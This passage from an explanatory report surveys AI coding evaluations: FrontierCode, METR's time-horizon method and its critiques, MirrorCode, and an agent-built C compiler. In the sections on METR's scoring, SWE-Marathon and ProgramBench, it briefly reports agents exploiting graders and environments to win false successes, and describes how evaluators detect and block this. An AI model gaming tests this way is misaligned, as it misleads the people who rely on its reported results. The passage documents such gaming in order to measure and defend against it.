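| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The newer version separates the models much more clearly. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10 points on the old version and by 28 on the new one.

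### What a score of 49.1% means

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result so far (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). The score averages partial marks, so it isn't the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch scores zero unless it clears every blocker, and no patch can score above 100%, so at least 49.1% of Fable's patches must have cleared them all. The share is higher if some of those patches lost marks for style.

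Fable's score depends heavily on which tasks Cognition includes, so it doesn't mean that Fable fails at half of ordinary programming work. In the first version of the benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

Maintainers wrote FrontierCode's grading criteria in advance, but programs and language models apply them to the patches that agents submit. A grade is therefore a prediction of what a maintainer would decide. To make these predictions more accurate, Lu and colleagues had each task author write deliberately bad solutions that might pass and unusual good ones that might fail. They report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. That figure comes from Cognition's own analysis, and outsiders can't audit the tasks as OpenAI audited SWE-bench, because Cognition keeps them private to prevent contamination.

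Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, too. It doesn't seem to have skewed the benchmark in favour of its own model, SWE-2, which fell from third place to sixth between the two versions. But it sells tools for professional programmers, so it benefits if people believe that its benchmark measures the hard part of programming.

The 49.1% also depends on the amount of inference compute, since Fable achieved it at its second-highest effort setting. At the highest setting, the average cost rose to $44.70 per task and the score fell. At the third-highest setting, a task cost $6.72, and Fable did about as well as Opus 5.5 did for $12.82. Developers usually publish the score from whichever setting did best, which makes all the models look slightly better.

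### Would a short revision be enough?

Human programmers usually have to revise a patch in response to review comments before it is merged, whereas the agents in METR's study and on FrontierCode get one attempt. The `LOG_WARNING()` patch scores zero, but a maintainer could point out the problem in one sentence and an agent could probably fix it in a minute. METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review, and it thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems.

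The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to something they could merge, which gives a rough idea of how much work was left. Before any adjustment, the models' test scores were 34.9 points above their acceptance rates, but only 23.8 points above the rate at which maintainers considered a patch more than 80% finished. If every accepted patch counted as more than 80% finished, then so did about a third of the rejected ones, and the maintainers judged the rest to be at most 80% finished. The 80% threshold is a low bar, since about 85% of the human patches cleared it.

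AISI's resubmission results on SWE-Bench Pro showed that agents can benefit from a second attempt, but any feedback they got there was limited to whether the tests had passed. A maintainer's comments are more informative but take the maintainer's time, so an agent that needs five rounds of them may not save anyone work. METR suggests a study comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision.

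## METR's time horizon: how long a task agents can finish

The two task lengths that METR estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one with tests judging success and one with maintainers, are time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant outside the benchmark. A horizon of two hours seems to show how large a job an agent can take on, which a score on SWE-bench Verified does not.

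### From timed experts to a curve

METR's tasks are self-contained jobs in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organization calculates a time horizon from them.

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed after 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task counts as four hours long.
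2. The agent gets the same instructions and makes six separate runs at each task, within a limit on tokens and time. A program scores each run.
3. METR looks for runs that exploited a flaw in the scoring, corrects their scores, and checks that the agent had enough tokens.
4. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which this curve passes through 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80%.

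If $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, the curve is

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ determines how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original estimates for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the whole curve of success rate against task length. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at 25 minutes to even at 137 minutes, which is 2.45 doublings, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by about 0.57. An eight-hour task is another 1.81 doublings longer, which lowers the odds to about 0.36 to 1, or a 26% chance of success.

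### What a two-hour horizon means

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish by how long those tasks take humans. Many people misread it as the time an agent can work on its own. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go and have less to look up. An agent can also run for a whole day and fail at a task that takes a person two hours.

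An agent also cannot reach a long time horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the previous attempts can understand.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across METR's data. If repeated runs at a task succeeded independently at the rates the curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. If an agent fails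 a two-hour task, a second run therefore has less than an even chance of succeeding.

Even a true 50% chance of success would be too low for most work, and an agent's 50% horizon can grow much more than its 80% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, about three times that of o3 earlier in the year. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for o3. METR attributes the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons to a flatter success curve in its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Some of the flatness may be noise, because Nguyen and Fithian found that forcing all agents to share one value of $\beta$ generally predicted new results better than giving each its own.

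METR says that over the long run the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The trend from 2019 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so the method doesn't build in this growth.

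In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person eight hours or longer, up from 14. It also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Recent progress looked faster, but the doubling time over the whole period stayed the same, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
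|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Older models did worse on the new set. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. So replacing some of the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

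The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. The first five rows of the next table come from Time Horizon 1.1. The last row is METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, reported in The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
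| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the technology news site The Information and reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

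If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubled every seven months. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between the two most recent doubling times in Time Horizon 1.1, so the update is better evidence that fast growth has continued than that it has sped up again.

The new estimate for GPT-6 Astra also agrees with the older ones. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and Astra was in use by September 2026. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow by a factor of about 6.9 in those ten months, from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes to about 37 hours. The agreement is only approximate, because the same calculation gives a range of 20 to 83 hours across Opus 4.5's interval.

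### Why the older tasks stopped working

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and even the enlarged set stopped at about 30 hours. When an agent passes most of the long tasks, the data don't show where its success rate would fall below half. The estimate then depends on a few results from the longest tasks and on extending the success-rate curve beyond them.

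The first sign of this was the interval for Opus 4.5, which reached about 21 hours on the original tasks. METR said it would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours, but it had too few long tasks to rule one out. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* called for tasks that take between 16 hours and five days, and asked why METR had not simply paid for more tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which a METR staff member wrote early in 2026, had warned that METR's evaluators might struggle to create new tasks fast enough to measure agents through the end of the year. It also predicted that agents would probably fail less than half the time on 24-hour tasks by then. METR did add longer tasks, and if its new estimates are right, the prediction about agents was correct.

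Much of the difficulty is the expert time needed to measure how long people take. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a task that takes a working week needs about 160 hours of their time, and more if some fail. Most of the human times in the November update are estimates.

### How much do errors in the human times matter?

In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so most of the long tasks already relied on estimates. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of all 228 tasks as lacking a valid measurement, usually because too few people succeeded or nobody could be timed.

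METR treats each task's length as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, instead allowed for uncertainty in those lengths due to failed attempts, tasks that no human had completed and the small number of attempts overall. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more.

| Change to METR's analysis | Effect on the horizons |
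|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Intervals 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | Horizons 28 to 47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the spread between people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter |

METR sets a task's length by averaging only the times of people who finished it, so counting failed attempts makes the horizons longer. If two people finish a task in five hours and two give up after ten, METR counts it as a five-hour task. A typical person would probably need longer, so an agent that completes it gets too little credit.

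The doubling time is more robust because an error that affects every task equally cancels out. If every task really took twice as long as recorded, every horizon would double and the time between doublings would stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the task wouldn't cancel. For example, ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, though the public data can't settle this. If it did, the recorded times of long tasks would be too short relative to the others, and real progress would be faster than the chart shows. If the estimates for the longest tasks are too high, real progress would be slower than the chart shows.

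If the newest horizons are off by a factor of two, that is one doubling, or 3.6 months of progress at the current rate, and a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months. Errors of this size matter a lot to someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a particular 40-hour job, but they barely change a forecast of when agents will reach a given level on tasks like METR's.

### Is a longer task a harder one?

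METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's public results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. Their simpler model replaces the straight line with a flexible curve $f$:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, and all models share $\beta$ and $f$. The shape of $f$ shows how human time translates into difficulty for an AI. A second version also estimates a separate difficulty for each task and allows for similarities among related tasks. They fitted each version to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions were more accurate than METR's straight line on all 12 measures they used.

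The fitted curve is close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes three minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range that leading models passed long ago. Some of the new estimates in that range fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

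Human time is still a strong predictor of difficulty across METR's tasks as a whole. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores $\alpha_j$ from their more detailed model without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's chart. So the chart seems to be a sound index of ability at software tasks, even where its units of human time are misleading.

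The relationship may not stay straight for longer tasks. If the curve is flat again between, say, 20 and 60 hours, models could pass through that range with little real improvement, and the horizon would jump. If it's unusually steep, progress could seem to stall. The relationship may also be weak for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding in which human time was barely related to AI success, and later work that found human time to be a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

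### Tidy tasks and people without context

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the chart often suggest AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though its tasks are unlike most of what those workers do. METR largely agrees, saying that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which often involves other people and goals that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on tests. The maintainers' verdict on Sonnet 4.5 was one example.

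METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. In a follow-up study, it found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves were very different. An agent with a week-long horizon in software could therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in another field. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on OpenAI's and Google's own work are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart.

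The people METR times are skilled, but they start each task without any background on it. A program's longtime maintainer might need 20 minutes for a fix that takes a newcomer two hours, mostly spent reading code. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer, and acknowledges that its times probably overstate how long an expert who knows the project would need. The comparison is still fair because the agent has no background either, but an employer who compares an agent with existing staff should expect it to replace fewer hours than its horizon suggests.

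Agents can also score well without doing the work. Automatic scoring makes thousands of runs practical, but agents can exploit it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, looks for others by hand, and has several people review the flagged ones before it changes any score. For Time Horizon 1.1, it also repaired or removed tasks that were easy to exploit. An exploit that nobody notices still counts as a success. Missed exploits matter most among the longest tasks because there are so few of them. Six false successes on one of the 31 long tasks would raise the group's success rate by about three percentage points.

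Weak software around the model would lower the horizon instead. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* criticized METR for not testing Claude Code or Codex, the harnesses that programmers actually use. By August 2026, METR listed both among the options it considers when setting up a new model on a small group of practice tasks. METR's own comparison suggests that the testing software usually matters less than the tasks. When METR moved to AISI's testing software, two of the five models it compared did significantly worse on the same tasks, and o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, but all the new estimates stayed within the old intervals.

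The token limit may be a larger problem, since the time horizons AISI measured on cybersecurity tasks rose about sevenfold when it allowed 20 times as many tokens. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens, which should prevent the worst of these errors.

### Testing judgment

In its November update, METR also tested agents on work that no program can score, because tidy tasks leave so much out. It chose tasks relevant to automating AI research, where deciding what to do next may matter as much as doing it. Developers can't easily train for such decisions with the method DeepSeek used for R1, because it may take months to find out whether a research direction is good.

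In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the proposals and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

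The first test did show progress. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR's researchers would require to adopt a proposal. How badly the models did also depends on how many proposals from human researchers would have passed. METR's maintainers rejected many human patches, and people probably disagree more about what makes a good experiment than about what makes a good patch.

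Designing an evaluation requires judgments that METR's other tasks leave out. A model proposing a test of whether agents can find security flaws, for example, has to decide whether anyone needs another such test, whether an agent could pass by a shortcut, and whether the result would change what a researcher believes. A proposal can include working code and still fail on all three, and the model could not discover this by running the code.

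METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate a doubling time like the one for software. A model that went from clearly below a standard to slightly above it in a year has improved, but nobody can say whether its time horizon doubled twice or ten times. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on judgment tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but told MIT Technology Review that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

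### Claude Mythos 5.2

The division between checkable work and judgment also matters for METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 alongside Fable 5.2. METR (2026) tested the model before release and recorded its observations on 23 September. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

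The first conclusion rests mainly on the model's strong performance on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic, which filled in a questionnaire and let METR interview a researcher. The task is named after a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. An agent in such a contest can try a change, measure the training time and try again, and this feedback makes extra inference compute useful. One strong result on a measurable task can show that a model is better than its predecessor, but not how long a project the model could finish without such a measurement.

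METR did this work without pay. It drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final version. METR had only ordinary access to the model through Anthropic's API, plus whatever information the company chose to share.

METR had much more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which refers to the version of Mythos 5.2 that METR had tested as "Model 3 Early". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Even people who saw the evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Outsiders can re-run the analysis behind METR's time horizons, as Nguyen and Fithian did, but they have to rely largely on METR's judgment for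 the most detailed assessment of one of the strongest models.

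## MirrorCode and Anthropic's C compiler: rebuilding whole programs

Writing a whole program requires choosing a design and keeping thousands of lines of code consistent with it, while fixing a bug can leave most of the design alone. The main evidence that agents can write whole programs comes from two 2026 projects. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. In the other project, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler for the C programming language.

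### How MirrorCode works

METR funded MirrorCode and developed it with Epoch AI. In *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) announced the first results in April as evidence that agents could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The full benchmark followed in June.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. The agent can run the original program with any input and see what it prints, but it can't read the source code. It also gets the documentation and some of the tests. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the original or use other people's libraries.

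Suppose the program has a command that removes a species from an evolutionary tree. The agent can run the command on a tree of three species and see how the program prints the remaining two. Then it can try to remove a species that isn't in the tree and read the error message. A test passes only if the new program prints exactly what the original does, including error messages.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI took them from the original program's test suite and from real data, and had language models help write more. The agent never sees about a third of the tests, so it can't pass by storing every answer in a table. A program counts as solved only if all the tests pass, including the hidden ones.

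ProgramBench, the similar benchmark on which Samway and colleagues tested their teams, relies more on rules to prevent cheating than MirrorCode does. The prompt that Samway and colleagues reproduce forbids agents to look for the source code, wrap the original program or install it, and warns that an automated judge will catch cheats and that their records will go on "an online wall of shame". MirrorCode's harness removes the opportunity to cheat by copying the agent's code for scoring to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

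Such precautions are worthwhile in long tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 large software tasks that used an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt. The agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks and tried to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of the attempts.

### Rebuilding gotree

One of MirrorCode's targets is gotree, a toolkit for the tree diagrams that biologists use to show how species are related. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251.

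The rebuilt program passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The one failure was an unusual case in a little-used command for editing dates. The task therefore doesn't count as solved under the benchmark's rule, though Epoch AI reasonably treats the program as near-perfect. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also rebuilt gotree in several other languages for $100 to $400 each, according to the benchmark's paper, as quoted in *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026).

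At 40 hours a week, Epoch AI's estimate is 80 to 680 hours of human work. To match the agent's $251, an engineer would have to charge $3.14 an hour if the work took 80 hours, or 37 cents an hour if it took 680. The saving would be large even if the estimate were several times too high, but the range is too wide to place gotree accurately on a scale like METR's time horizon.

The simple harness gave a single agent a command line, a file editor and a tool that ran the visible tests without ending the attempt. When the context window filled up, compaction replaced earlier context with a summary so the agent could continue. Rebuilding a program is probably a favourable case for compaction, because the original program, its documentation and the tests remain available, and an agent that has lost a detail can run the program again. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) bases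 the claim in its title on tests of rebuilding programs, replicating research papers and training small models. An agent working from a conversation with a customer, however, might be unable to recover what a summary left out.

The large budget mattered too. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task. A $10 limit would have stopped the gotree run at about 4% of its total cost. A single run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days without human help.

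### Where agents failed

In June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar. Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1 on the same tasks, but GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5.

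At least one run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs (68%), and the best run passed over 99% of the tests for four more. The 68% is higher than any single model's solve rate because it counts a program as solved after one perfect run by any model. Agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code. They also did badly on `giac_subset`, a mathematics package, and mailauth, a library that checks whether emails are authentic. Even failed runs usually passed at least 90% of the tests, but on a program with 2,000 tests, a 90% pass rate still means 200 wrong outputs.

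The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but the paper says Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. The paper may be counting near-perfect runs as successes, as Epoch AI does with gotree, or pkl may not belong to the group that Epoch AI calls large. Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty here. The target `qsv_select` only selects and reorders table columns, yet it is listed at 87,000 lines, presumably because the count covers the whole toolkit it comes from.

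Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.7. On Epoch AI's combined index of software engineering benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores on MirrorCode's regularly updated leaderboard can't be compared directly with those in the paper because the test conditions differ. The leaderboard leaves out the small programs and gives each attempt up to 10 billion tokens and seven days. In the paper, attempts had no time limit, but only those on large programs could use more than 1 billion tokens.

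*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) reported much worse results at about the same time. None of the nine models it tested fully reproduced any of its 200 programs. Some of the programs are very large, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the database SQLite, and a user manual covers only a tiny part of what FFmpeg does. Agents on ProgramBench also have to find out for themselves what to test, whereas MirrorCode's agents can run about two thirds of the tests as they work. Inference compute can also differ greatly. The lone Sol agent in Samway and colleagues' study spent 38 cents per task on ProgramBench, less than a six-hundredth of the cost of the gotree run.

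### How 16 agents wrote a C compiler

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. Much of the world's basic software, including Linux, is written in C, and the standard free C compiler is GCC. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new C compiler in the language Rust in early 2026. Carlini wanted it to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and to use no outside code except Rust's standard library.

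An ordinary Claude Code session eventually stops and waits for the user. Carlini put each agent in an endless loop instead.

1. The harness starts a session in a fresh, isolated environment and gives the agent a copy of the shared code. The prompt, always the same, tells the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work and continue until the compiler is perfect.
2. The agent reads the project's notes and chooses a problem, usually the most obvious one. It claims the problem by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder.
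3. If two agents claim the same problem, the version-control system Git accepts only one claim, and the other agent has to choose something else.
4. The agent does the work, merges the changes that other agents have made in the meantime, uploads its own and deletes the text file.
5. The session ends and the harness starts another.

The agents had no manager and could not message each other. Each new session started with an empty context window, so earlier work carried over only through the code, its history and the notes. Carlini told the agents to update the notes frequently, and agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of what they had already tried.

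Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. An unattended agent works to pass the tests it is given, so a faulty test leads it to solve the wrong problem. Carlini collected good compiler test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes.

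He also adapted the test output to the model's weaknesses. Long printouts fill the context window, so the tests printed only a few lines and saved the rest in a file that the agent could search. Claude has no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, which let it tell whether a change had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered everything.

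The agents could easily divide the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each could take a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was harder to divide because it was a single test that either passed or failed. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. Suppose the kernel had only eight source files. The harness compiles six of them with GCC and two, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel works, those two files aren't the problem. If it fails, the harness compiles one of the two with GCC instead and tries again, until it finds the file that the new compiler gets wrong. Each agent starts with different files, so the agents find different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed a further search to find those.

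Carlini gave some agents jobs other than adding features. He assigned one to merge duplicated code, one to make the compiler faster and one to improve the programs the compiler produced. Others criticised the overall design or wrote documentation.

### What the compiler could and could not do

The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three types of processor, along with SQLite, FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. On the same project, Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real program.

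Carlini thinks $20,000 is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself. But the figure doesn't include his time on the harness and tests, or what he had learned by trying the project with earlier models. The agents wrote the code without supervision, but Carlini, a skilled researcher, kept changing the conditions they worked under.

He lists several shortcomings.

- On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' version took more than 60, so the compiler hands this stage to GCC.
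- A compiler normally relies on an assembler and a linker to turn its output into a finished program. The agents had begun to write both, but these were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's do with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.
- It can't build every project, so it doesn't yet replace an ordinary compiler.
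- The Rust code is reasonable but well below an expert's.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and mostly failed, because new features and repairs often broke something else. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of Opus 4.6's abilities, though that model is now several releases old.

The 99% pass rate comes from test suites that had also guided the agents, with nothing like MirrorCode's hidden third. Outsiders soon supplied tests that the agents had not seen. A revised version of *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs* (2025) reports an experiment in which a program generated C code for one minute and ran it through both GCC and the new compiler. It found two differences. C forbids a programmer to define the same variable twice in one block:

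```c
int x = 1;
int x = 2;
```

GCC rejects this, but the new compiler accepts it, along with global variables whose starting value isn't a constant, which C doesn't allow either. Building Linux or Doom would never have revealed these faults, because working programs don't contain such errors. But programmers rely on the compiler to catch them while writing code. Two older testing tools found further bugs, none of them the same.

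Chris Lattner, the creator of the Swift language and the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner argues that AI is automating the writing of code, which makes the design and long-term maintenance of programs more important, and that rewriting and translating existing software is becoming a job for AI.

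### Cursor's browser

In January 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, tried a larger project. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how hundreds of agents working at once spent close to a week on a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Unlike Carlini's agents, they had a hierarchy. According to Willison's post about the experiment, planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. When Willison got the browser running, Google's homepage looked mostly right, but the buttons were badly styled, a huge plus sign floated near one of them, and the name on the browser tab was garbled. He had expected a browser built mostly by AI to appear by 2029, and was impressed to see one so early. In February, Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* reported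 that the models had failed in predictable ways and that the company had built a new harness to deal with this. The browser has ten times as much code as the C compiler, but a line count is weak evidence that a program works, and visible faults on one of the simplest pages on the web suggest that much remained to be done.

### Projects that are easy to check

All three projects had unusually clear goals. MirrorCode's agents could settle almost any question about what their program should do by running the original. Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC, and C has a written standard. Browsers also have published standards, with large test suites, which Willison calls "the cheat code" for such a project. Most new software has none of these references. A company that wants a new booking system has to decide what should happen when two customers try to book the last seat, and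 an agent can't find the answer by running an existing program.

In a comment under Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a reader describes the MirrorCode programs as collections of standard functions that an agent can write one at a time, with little overall design. The reader thinks this is an ideal setting for language models and considers a 56% solve rate poor for the money spent.

gotree fits this description fairly well. With 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands, it has at most 400 lines per command on average, and an agent can write and test many of the commands separately. But the reader's explanation doesn't account for all the results. ruff, on which agents did worst, checks code against hundreds of separate rules and so ought to be easy to divide up. In a compiler, on the other hand, the parts depend heavily on one another, and the agents still produced one that could build Linux.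 They had most trouble near the end, when changes in one place broke code elsewhere, so the size of a project seems to matter less than how many of its parts an agent has to consider at once.

Even if agents could rebuild only programs like these, that would be useful, because companies often have to move old software to a new language and can use the old program as the reference, much as in MirrorCode. The hidden tests check whether a copy behaves like the original, but not whether people or other agents could keep developing it. On ProgramBench, models tended to put everything into a single file, unlike human programmers.

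### Could the models have remembered the code?

MirrorCode's targets are open-source programs, so the models have probably seen the originals in training. Epoch AI tested how well models remembered each program. Agents rebuilt several programs that the models showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some that they did show signs of having memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memory doesn't explain most of the results and expects the ability to carry over to unfamiliar programs, but it can't rule out that memory helped.

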